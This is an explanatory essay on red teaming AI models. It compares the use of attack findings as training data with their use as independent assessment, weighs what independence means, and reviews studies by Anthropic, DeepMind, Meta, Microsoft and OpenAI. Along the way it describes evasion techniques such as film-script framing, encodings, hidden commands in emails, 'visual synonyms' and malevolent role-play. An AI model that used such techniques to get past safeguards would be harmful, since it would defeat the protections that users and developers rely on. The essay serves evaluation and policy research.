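# Red teaming as a source of training data and as independent assessment

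## The two uses of red teaming and how they conflict

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it behave in harmful or unwanted ways, using either people or programs. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, or hide a command in an email that an AI assistant will later summarise. AI developers, governments, specialist firms, academics and members of the public all do this, though they do not all agree on what counts as red teaming.

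The failures that red teaming finds are useful in two ways. In the training use, a developer treats them as data and changes the model or its safeguards so that the same failures stop happening. In the assessment use, the developer or anyone else treats the results as evidence of how likely the system is to fail. One exercise often serves both purposes, but the training use can undermine the assessment use. After a developer has trained a model on a set of attacks, good behaviour under those attacks is weak evidence of good behaviour under different ones.

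### From a successful attack to a changed model

A chat model starts as a neural network that its developers train to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. This network can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse comes mostly from a second period of training, called post-training. The developers usually begin by fine-tuning the network on examples of good answers. Next they collect human preference data by having people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many such judgements to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes an answer as input and outputs a score predicting how well people would like it. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the chat model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm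 adjusts the chat model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

In this view, a refusal is an answer that post-training has made probable for certain requests. The developers have no exact list of these requests. They can see that the model refuses a plain question about bomb-making, but they can't simply tell from the weights whether it will also refuse the same question written as a scene in a film script, in Dutch, or in a text encoding that hides the words from a casual reader, so they have to test each version.

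Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages. The organisers assemble a team and set its objectives; the team writes attacks and enters them into the model; it checks the outputs for harmful ones; and the organisation acts on the findings. Attackers can adapt during the exercise, for example by writing more prompts that open with a request for a story if those work well. A benchmark test, by contrast, gives every model the same fixed list of prompts.

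The training use begins in the fourth stage, but it is not automatic. Ofcom stresses that red teaming finds problems that need mitigation and does not itself mitigate them. A firm can respond by retraining the model, adding filters that block certain inputs or outputs, widening its next round of tests, or delaying or restricting a release. It can also do nothing, and experts told Ofcom that firms eager to launch sometimes do. Outsiders can find it hard to know which of these happened. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises, most of them by private companies. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The reports often left out details of the fixes, so readers could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks.

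When a firm does retrain, it takes a prompt that worked and either pairs it with a safe answer as a fine-tuning example or uses the harmful and safe answers together as preference data. Microsoft did both for its Phi-3 family of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage loop in which the developers assembled safety data, trained on it, ran benchmarks to choose which versions of the model to put forward, gave those to the company's AI red team, and used the weaknesses the team found to decide what further data to make. They repeated the loop several times. This is a break-fix cycle, in which a red team finds failures, the developer trains the model on them, and the red team attacks again.

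The same division of labour holds across the company. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written from inside the company's red team, says that the team's task is only to identify risks, while product teams develop the fixes. Elsewhere the roles are less distinct. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 practitioners in China, who included engineers who did red teaming and product managers responsible for it, as well as dedicated testers.

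Recent work automates the whole loop. In *ReSI* (2026), a scheme for repeated safety training, several attack programs draw harmful requests from a pool, turn them into attacks on the current model and may adapt them to its replies. Attacks that get unsafe responses go into a dataset with those responses, and the dataset guides the next round of training. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes the same loop and adds that the attacks are new for each version of the model, so that they also catch weaknesses introduced by earlier updates. Both papers describe this stage under the heading "Red-Teaming Assessment", although it produces training data.

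### What the older practice kept apart

Red teaming spread from the military to computer security and then to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red and blue for opposing sides to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy, which it says the Prussian army adopted in 1812. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. By the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency was sending independent evaluators to attack classified computer systems as an enemy would.

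Official glossaries still describe red teaming this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. Its objective is to improve security by showing what damage a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. The *blue team* defends the organisation over a significant period, under rules that a neutral white team enforces. The red team therefore helps improve security by demonstration, and others make the repairs. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further, saying that red teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it.

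The attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) have to talk at some point, or the defenders learn nothing. In what security people call purple teaming, the two teams share what they did and saw, and work out the fixes together. The timing matters a good deal. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a framework, TIBER-EU, for controlled attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), only a small control team at the firm knows that a test is under way, because the test is meant to establish how well the blue team detects and answers an attack without warning. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires a joint exercise within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, on matters such as the weaknesses the attackers found, other steps they could have taken and the repairs the firm is considering.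 Joint work during the attack phase is a last resort, for cases such as a blue team that has uncovered the test and can't be persuaded otherwise by a cover story.

The bank therefore gets its measurement before anyone coaches the defenders. In a break-fix cycle, coaching and measuring alternate, so every measurement after the first is of a model already changed in response to earlier findings. This may well be a good way to make a model harder to break. A fix can introduce a new weakness, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that continual purple teaming may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of red teaming would. But that doesn't settle how much the later measurements are worth.

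### What an attack success rate measures

Those measurements are usually attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour under a stated procedure and scoring rule. If a team makes 200 attempts and a judge (a person or a program) counts 10 as successful, the rate is 5%.

The attack success rate is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of the probability that an attack from some wider population would succeed, which nobody observes directly. To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the population contains and how often each occurs, and what the attacker is allowed to know and do. Changing any of these can change the result. Suppose each try at a request has an independent 3% chance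 of working. A tester who allows one try per request will report about 3%, while a tester who allows ten, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰) for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing the two-year survival rate of patients on one treatment with the three-year rate on another.

People who use red teaming to assess whether a model is safe to release want to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has dealt with the known failures. That risk depends on things a red team can't measure alone, such as how many people will attack the system and how much harm each successful attack would do. A red team can estimate how often attacks succeed, but it needs held-out attacks to do so, which the developer keeps out of training and out of the decisions that shape training.

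The second half of that definition is easy to overlook. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate on some list, the list has shaped the product, even if none of its items were in the training data. It is also not quite enough for an attack to be new. An automated loop that generates new attacks for every version, from the same pool of requests and with the same programs, produces attacks that the model has not seen but that probably resemble those it trained on.

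### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a red team makes 1,000 attacks on a model, one attempt each, and 50 succeed. The developer trains the model on those 50 failures, with a safe answer in place of each harmful one. The red team runs its 1,000 attacks again, and 2 succeed. A second team, which has seen neither the old attacks nor the training data, then makes 1,000 new attacks on the retrained model, and 30 succeed.

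| Test | Successes | Rate | The question at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team's attacks, original model | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | How often did this team get through before the fix? |
| The same attacks, retrained model | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | Did the fix work on the attacks that prompted it? |
| New team's attacks, retrained model | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | How often does an attack get through that the developer has not trained against? |

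The 0.2% is a real result, and the developer's engineers need it. If 20 of the 50 old failures had remained, something would have gone wrong in the training. The engineers also have reason to examine the 2 successful attacks, since either might have failed before the retraining, which could mean that the retraining introduced a new weakness.

Readers of a safety report need the new team's 3% figure, because attackers will not limit themselves to the first team's list, and some will deliberately look for attacks that are not on it. A reader who relied on the 0.2% figure would expect about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts like the new team's, but the better estimate is 300. A report that announced a fall from 5% to 0.2% would be accurate but would mislead most readers about the remaining risk.

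The drop from 5% to 3% doesn't show how much the training helped, because different people made the two sets of attacks, and the new team may be better or worse at it. To measure the effect of training, someone would have to run the new team's attacks on the original model as well. If 60 of them succeeded there, the training halved the success rate for attacks of this kind. If 30 did, the training had no measurable effect beyond the first team's list. Once the developer trains on the 30 new failures, the 3% may be out of date, and the next assessment will need new attacks because this set, like the first, has been used for training.

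Published reports do not always make clear where their figures belong in this table. Microsoft tested the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle, using prompts from its red team, and *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports 75% less harmful content on average. How much of that improvement would carry over to other people's attacks depends on whether those prompts, or very similar ones, were also used in training.

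The gap between 0.2% and 3% is invented, and in real models it could be negligible or much larger. Training on 50 failures might teach a model to refuse whole families of attack, so that new attacks would fail almost as often as the old ones and reusing a test would do little harm. Or the model might learn to refuse close copies of those attacks and not much else. Only experiments that compare trained-on attacks with new ones can show which is closer to the truth.

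It is also uncertain whether independent testers would close the gap. There are good reasons to want them, since Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked. But an independent team's attacks are not necessarily held out from training. Microsoft's red team worked independently of the staff who did Phi-3's safety training, and its findings still went into the training data. If an outside team gives its successful attacks to the developer, those could also become training data, and the team would then need new attacks for the next round.

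## Whether independence is part of the definition of red teaming

Most current definitions of red teaming don't require independence, so when a company says it red teamed a model, readers can't assume that someone other than the developer did the testing. The definitions also differ on what the findings are for, which matters at least as much to anyone who wants to treat a result as evidence.

### What the definitions require

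The clearest claim for independence comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which defines red teaming as the "independent application" of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques, to help someone "make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product". Those two purposes correspond roughly to the assessment use and the training use. WiredGov's April 2026 notice, *Red Teaming Handbook*, repeats the wording, so the definition is still in circulation.

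The definition does not say what the work must be independent of, and the Ministry loosens the requirement elsewhere in the handbook. The previous edition, from 2013, was about independent red teams. The 2021 edition moves away from them because formal teams take time and money to set up and may be too slow for fast-moving events. It encourages people to apply the techniques to their own work as a daily habit, a "red team mindset". The Ministry still thinks a separate team is best for the longer exercises.

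The handbook also uses "red team" for a different activity, which is challenging an organisation's plans and assumptions. It calls the group that plays the enemy a "red cell", which the Ministry says people often confuse with a red team. Attacking a chatbot is closer to a red cell's work, and the handbook's description of red cells doesn't mention independence.

American doctrine is similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* describes a 2016 note in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended teams of independent experts to critique operations during planning. The critique goes to the commanders and staffs responsible for the plan. In both countries, independence seems to mean being separate from the people who wrote the plan, which a team could be while working for the same organisation.

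The computer security definition in NIST's glossary comes from a 2022 US government instruction. The definition's stated aim is to improve security, but it does not require independence, so an organisation's own employees could meet it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines AI red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, puts no condition on who does the probing. It says teams identify risks so that they can apply safeguards, and then re-run their evaluations to see whether the safeguards worked. Unless someone brings new attacks to the re-run, this break-fix cycle produces the same kind of figure as the 0.2% in the invented example above.

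President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, came close to assuming that red teams are not independent. It described red teaming as structured testing to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI".

Even critics of relying on red teaming define it in much the same way. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, describes a method in which people, traditionally a company's own security engineers, try to make a system produce undesired outcomes. The goal is to find the flaws and then ways to fix them.

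### One programme with both purposes

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals for the outside experts whom the company recruits, which include both helping to fix its systems and assessing them independently. The first is to find new risks. For example, testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice. The second is to get past existing safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E evaded its defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. The third is to contribute specialist knowledge of fields such as law and medicine. The fourth is "independent assessment", which Ahmad and colleagues say makes results more trustworthy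 by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

These experts are independent mainly in that they don't work for OpenAI. The company's staff generally decide first which areas to test, although the testers can widen them. OpenAI also selects the testers, decides which version of the model they see and writes their instructions. It then uses their findings in development. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like those its red teamers had written, to build automated tests that it could repeat on later versions.

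### Six exercises under one name

Feffer and colleagues found that practice varied as much as the definitions. They compared six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the 2023 DEF CON security conference, where visitors attacked several companies' models. Some teams were hand-picked experts from inside and outside the company, others were crowdworkers or conference visitors, and DeepMind used language models as the attackers.

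The choice of team affected what the red teaming found. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Experts had more time and looked at different risks in more detail. Two of the six reports mention six or seven months of red teaming before release.

The purposes of red teaming ranged from narrow (risks to national security) to very broad (any "harmful" behaviour), and broad ones were more common. Some early work called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do, with little stress testing.

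Only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from its 2022 study, while the national security findings stayed private because they were too sensitive. Reports usually gave costs for crowdworkers but not for experts. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming may be useful as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting it as the answer to every regulatory concern about safety verges on "security theater", meaning precautions made for show that give little protection.

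### The parts of independence

"External" covers many arrangements, so it helps to treat independence as several properties, each of which a team can have to a different degree. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit research group, asked NIST for standards on the selection and pay of testers, their scope and methods, their access, and who decides what results to report and to whom. Another property is the testers' place in the organisation, which is what people usually mean by independence.

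An internal team can have some organisational independence, as Microsoft's did in the work on Phi-3.

Financial independence is harder to achieve. According to Ee and colleagues, the outside experts who tested GPT-4 each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, and OpenAI paid them about $100 an hour. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to keep the client happy, though a fee doesn't make a finding false. Experience in other kinds of auditing also raises concerns about how long the auditor has served the client and what else the auditor sells to it. Ee and colleagues want developers to give testers enough time, funding and computing power, but they acknowledge that this may conflict with independence and suggest public funding to avoid the conflict. Unpaid testers can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give a red teamer an advantage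 in research or business.

Whoever chooses the scope of a red-teaming exercise decides what it can miss. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that a system may look free of discrimination because nobody asked the red team to test for it. An overly prescriptive brief also discourages testers from looking for risks that nobody has anticipated.

Access often depends on the developer's cooperation. Ee and colleagues argue that ordinary commercial access may not be enough for an accurate assessment, and that testers may need to fine-tune the model or compare it with related ones. For its tests of biological risk in 2023, Anthropic gave experts an interface without the monitoring that covers its public products and taught them how to get past the model's refusals. Testers working without the company's cooperation could not have had this access or training.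 But a developer can attach conditions to access, so a team may give up some independence over what it tests or publishes in order to examine the model more closely.

Whoever controls publication decides what everyone else learns about red teaming results. OpenAI summarised its outside experts' results in the GPT-4 system card, the safety report it published with the model. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records a proposal by Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, that guidelines should address who will see the reports and who can verify them.

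### First, second and third parties

Auditors use only three terms for these relationships. In first-party testing, a developer tests its own product. In second-party testing, the tester has a business relationship with the developer. In product certification, the second party is usually a customer checking a supplier, while writers on AI auditing often mean a contractor whom the developer hires. In third-party testing, the tester is neither the developer nor its customer or contractor.

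Microsoft has done both first- and second-party testing with related systems. After learning of GPT-4 in October 2022, it had more than 20 of its own specialists probe the raw model, which OpenAI had made and Microsoft wanted to use in its products. This was a second-party test, since Microsoft was a customer checking a supplier's model. Later, more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat, which Microsoft built on GPT-4, in a first-party test.

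The labels can be used loosely. Ee and colleagues call the work of OpenAI's paid GPT-4 experts "third-party stress testing", although the experts would be second parties under the definition that includes contractors. A reader who sees "third-party" in a safety report still needs to know who paid the testers, who set the scope and who could publish the findings.

### Who tests and what happens to the findings

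None of these parts of independence determines whether a developer will train on the findings. The table gives a real exercise for each combination of independence and training use. "Training use" here includes changes to safeguards around the model as well as to the model itself.

| | Training use | Assessment use |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Microsoft staff attacked Bing Chat every week and worked with the teams responsible for its safeguards. | DeepMind researchers used one language model to attack another, Gopher, and reported how it failed. |
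| Outsiders | Outside experts got past DALL-E's defences, and OpenAI strengthened them before release. | RAND, a research organisation, had mock attackers plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and experts judged the plans. |

The two assessments had quite different designs. At DeepMind, the attacking model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful answers. The Frontier Model Forum presents this as a way to find failures on a scale that human testers can't easily reach. In the RAND exercise, as Ee and colleagues describe it, 14 groups of three people had either one of two language models or only the internet, and eight specialists in security and biology assessed their plans. The internet-only groups let the researchers examine what a model added to information already available.

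A red-teaming exercise can begin as an assessment and later become a source of training data, for instance if a developer trains a new model on the questions that Gopher failed. An internal team could also write new attacks, keep them from everyone involved in training, and produce a better estimate of the attack success rate than an outside team whose attacks the developer had already trained on. Independence would still help, because readers would otherwise have to trust the company that the attacks had been kept secret.

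The right to publish, which is part of independence, can conflict with keeping attacks held out. An outside team that publishes its full list of attacks lets others check its work, but it also gives every developer training examples.

### The case for requiring independence

Fazelpour and colleagues make the conflict-of-interest argument most forcefully. They write that red teaming must be "concrete, transparent, and independent" to be truly effective, and that otherwise it risks becoming a rubber stamp for the industry's products. A company that chooses the targets, the team and the standard of success can certify itself, and it also controls how others might hold it accountable. OpenAI partly concedes the point in its paper, which lists fewer conflicts of interest as a benefit of bringing in outsiders.

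Outsiders who see a problem may be unable to act on it. Feffer and colleagues note that external teams often have no power to block a release, and suggest mixed teams, with a duty to disclose what the team recommended and what the developer did. The argument for independence also concerns what makes red teaming effective. An exercise with serious conflicts of interest may be poor red teaming but still be red teaming, just as a biased survey is still a survey.

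Friedler and colleagues are more concerned with public trust. They argue that private testing is a missed chance to build it, and they recommend outside access, disclosure of findings, honesty about what the tests can't assess, and resources to fix the problems they reveal. They also want red teaming to be used alongside external audits and other forms of public oversight. Their example of openness is the DEF CON event, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models and judges accepted about half of the submissions as genuine vulnerabilities.

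Some participants said that the event failed to meet the definition of red teaming. They objected that the organisers had fixed its 21 challenges in advance, so nobody could discover a kind of failure the organisers hadn't thought of. Their objection did not concern independence. Friedler and colleagues allow closed exercises if the team includes people far enough from the system's creation to find unexpected failures.

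A third argument appeals to the meaning of the term. The UK Ministry of Defence says that red teams traditionally gave an external view, separate from that of the "home team". This is good evidence that the older idea of a red team included distance from the designers, but weaker evidence that it included independence in pay or publication, which is not in the ministry's handbook definition. Ordinary usage in AI also counts against the argument, because people speak of "external" red teams, and the word would be redundant if every red team were external. For example, Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

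### The case against requiring it

Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams are useful for making early observations that guide later outside testing, and for cases where legal or intellectual property concerns make outside access impractical. Ee and colleagues reply that developers could remove part of this advantage by giving outside teams deeper access through secure research interfaces and lifting the limits on how many requests they may send.

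The argument from early repair seems stronger. At Microsoft, weekly attacks on Bing Chat uncovered new risks during development, and staff could change their priorities in response. Ee and colleagues want strong independence for outside scrutiny, but they also want developers to start safety work earlier, because waiting to test and repair a finished system could cost more and miss more problems. Under a strict definition, developers could still do this early work, but they couldn't call it red teaming.

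Ee and colleagues ask NIST to distinguish "in-house stress testing" from third-party stress testing, large public events and "adversary simulation", in which skilled people pursue a realistic malicious goal, perhaps for weeks. They consider adversary simulation the closest to red teaming in the traditional cybersecurity sense. It differs from the others in how the attackers behave, and a company's own staff could in principle do it.

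Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may make people share less about possible vulnerabilities. Regulators and the public still need something like an audit, so the warning is perhaps a better reason to run separate exercises than to do without outside scrutiny.

The most practical objection to requiring independence is that it would exclude most of what people now call red teaming. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, only the one at DEF CON had outside organisers, and even there the developers supplied access to the models. The requirement would also exclude most automated attack loops, since developers run them on their own models. The Frontier Model Forum treats AI red teaming as an umbrella term for many techniques, and it has an obvious interest in a definition that includes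 its members' work. Fazelpour and colleagues would answer that this breadth is the problem, because it lets companies claim credit for a loosely defined practice.

Their criticism is fair for announcements that a model has "undergone red teaming" with little further detail. But a new definition would probably not help much, because "independent" is almost as loose a term as "red teaming". OpenAI already applies it to a programme in which OpenAI chooses the testers, the starting scope and the access to the model. Detailed disclosure would be harder to evade. Heidari's proposed criteria and the question bank of Feffer and colleagues both cover how many insiders and outsiders were on the team, what access they had and who will see the reports. The question bank also covers the team's incentives and how the developer will evaluate its fixes. Neither covers whether the developer trained on the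 same attacks that it later used to check those fixes.

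## Studies that turned attacks into training data

Researchers were training language software on red-team attacks by 2019. Later studies differ in what they trained and how they tested the results. Several used the same conversations, or the same automated judge, for both training and testing, which affects how much the reported improvements mean.

### What each kind of training needs

To turn an attack into a training example, a developer saves the whole conversation, because an answer such as "yes, definitely" is harmless after some questions and dangerous after others. The attacker, another person or a program then labels the answer as harmful or acceptable. The remaining steps depend on what the developer wants to train.

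Training a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, requires only texts and their labels. The developer can use the classifier to block bad messages to or from a chatbot without changing the chatbot. Training a reward model requires two answers to the same message and a label showing which is worse. Fine-tuning the chatbot requires a good answer written by a person or another model, but reinforcement learning doesn't.

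Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a joke and gets one that insults an ethnic group. To train a classifier, the developer labels the joke "offensive". To train a reward model, the developer pairs it with a milder joke that the chatbot also produced and marks the insulting one as worse. For fine-tuning, someone writes the answer the chatbot should have given. The tester's request can also go into a test set with almost no extra work, which is probably one reason training and assessment so often share data.

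### Retraining between rounds of attack

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes an early break-fix cycle for language software, with a name and method borrowed from earlier work on writing secure programs. The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise offensive language, using about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then paid online crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would accept as safe. Workers could win up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try.

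After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and asked workers to beat the new version. They did this for three rounds. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 against the original classifier to 2.56 against the first retrained version and 1.6 against the second. The workers wrote new messages for each version. From the second round on, a message had to fool the original classifier as well, but this hardly affected the scores because fewer than 1% of messages fooled only the new version.

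Workers attacked the third retrained version differently, by continuing an existing conversation with an offensive remark. Their average score rose to 2.89. They could now imply an insult that depended on the earlier messages, and the classifier had learned only from single messages. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these remarks and trained on them too, but did not report another round of attacks on the resulting classifier.

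They also tested each version on a tenth of every round's messages, which they had set aside for this purpose. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of messages it flags that are actually offensive, and has a maximum of 100. On the third round's messages, the final single-message classifier scored 59.9. A comparison classifier, trained on the same number of offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier, scored 13.7. Training on attacks therefore helped much more against this kind of attack than training on ordinary abuse.

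The stored messages are a less demanding test than a new round of attacks, since they came from the same batch as some of the training data. Workers had also collected only messages that the previous version missed, so that version scored exactly zero on them. Retraining also reduced the share of alarms that were correct on the original Wikipedia comments, from 85% to 71%.

Meta applied the cycle to a chatbot from a family of models it released for others to download. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and staff of outside firms. Meta used the results to fine-tune the chatbot and train its reward models. Over several rounds, the number of successful attack prompts that one person could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. When Meta re-ran prompts that had worked on earlier versions,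 new versions refused 90% of them on average.

The hourly figure is more informative about residual risk because it comes from people writing new prompts, though they worked within the same programme that supplied the training data. The 90%, like the 0.2% in the invented example above, shows that most of the fixes worked. Microsoft's figure for Phi-3 could be closer to either kind.

### Attacks written by a language model

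Because human attackers are slow and expensive, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried using a language model instead in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In this DeepMind exercise, described in the previous section, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (weights), served as both the attacker and the chatbot. The automated scorer was a smaller classifier that flagged offensive answers. Given little more than the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive answers.

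The researchers used these failures to train the attacker rather than the chatbot. In one version, they fine-tuned it on the questions that had worked. In another, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for provoking offensive answers, and its success rate rose above 40%. By then, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this repetition of successful patterns, known as mode collapse, as a weakness of the method. A developer who trained a chatbot on such attacks would mostly be fixing the same failure repeatedly, and the 40% rate would not reliably indicate how often other questions provoke offensive answers.

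Perez and colleagues proposed several repairs to the chatbot itself. They traced one offensive joke to Gopher's training text, where it appeared 546 times, and suggested deleting such material before training future versions. They also suggested blocking certain phrases, rewriting the chatbot's instructions and training it to make particular answers less likely. They didn't retrain the chatbot and attack it again, so the study has no before-and-after comparison. In their view, finding no failures would have been evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question they had tested.

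This automated study still relied heavily on older human attacks. Its classifier was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. The researchers also compared their machine-written questions with the human ones in that collection, and in later experiments they gave the attacker some of the collection's conversations to imitate. The automated attacks did find things that the human ones had missed. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's answers that most often signalled offence, 37 were absent from the human collection.

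### One set of conversations for training and measurement

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic used red teaming both as assessment and as a source of training data in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Their stated aim was to "simultaneously discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. The workers chose their own topics and were told to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges.

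After each message, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to find a failure and gave Anthropic the comparisons it needed for a reward model. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), so a few minutes of work produced both training data and a measurement of the attack's success.

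Ganguli and colleagues attacked models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and built four types of chatbot at each size.

| Type of chatbot | Safety measure | Attacks on the 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameter versions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one sample conversation shows the model how to act as a chatbot | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations show helpful, honest and harmless answers | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 |
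| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 answers, and a reward model picks the least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training adjusts the model to raise the reward model's score | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 |

One number in the table is far larger than the others because Anthropic used the attacks on the largest prompted chatbot to train its reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the training. Crowdworkers' attacks supplied the preferences about harmlessness, and a separate set of conversations supplied those about helpfulness. Anthropic needed both because a chatbot can avoid all harm by refusing to help with anything. The workers never wrote better answers themselves, so the preferred answer was only the less harmful of the two on the screen and could still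 be bad.

The chatbots in the last two rows of the table relied on this reward model for their safety. Earlier attacks had therefore shaped these chatbots, and workers then made 11,852 new attacks on them. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and workers did not know which one they had. But the attackers came from the same pool and had the same instructions, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of all the attacks. The test therefore shows how the safety measures held up against more attacks of the same general kind, but not how they would hold up against people with other skills or more time.

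#### The scaling result and its judge

The best-known finding is that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection overall, although the researchers thought that chatbots that used it often avoided harm by being evasive. The prompted chatbots were about as easy to attack as the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompting had made models less toxic in their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that those prompts had been less adversarial than people in conversation.

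The trend with size appears in the harmlessness score, which is the lowest score that any answer in a conversation received. The workers' own ratings showed no clear relation to size. Although the attacks were new, the harmlessness score came from the reward model, and the reinforcement learning had trained the chatbots to raise that model's score. Larger chatbots may have become safer, or they may have become better at writing answers that the reward model scored highly. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, so there is stronger evidence that it made attacks harder.

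The workers' ratings also have problems. Other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations and often disagreed with the workers and with one another about which attacks had succeeded. Agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. The main results, including the disagreement between the two measures, held when the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between workers, the harmfulness of what each worker was trying to do and the platform that had recruited them.

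The researchers reported limitations in the dataset. Anthropic's own staff found that they could get harmful answers from the reinforcement learning chatbot by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the dataset contains no attacks of this type. None of the workers asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Some workers, who were paid per task, reused one sentence with a few words changed. Splitting the data at random into training and test sets is therefore risky, because near-copies of training examples can end up in the test set.

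### What the dataset notes allow

Anthropic released the attacks in August 2022, and Ganguli and colleagues published them with a datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset's creation and intended use. Each record contains the conversation, the model's type and size, the worker's rating and the harmlessness score. The listed contents don't include the answers that workers didn't choose, so the transcripts differ from the comparisons that trained the reward model.

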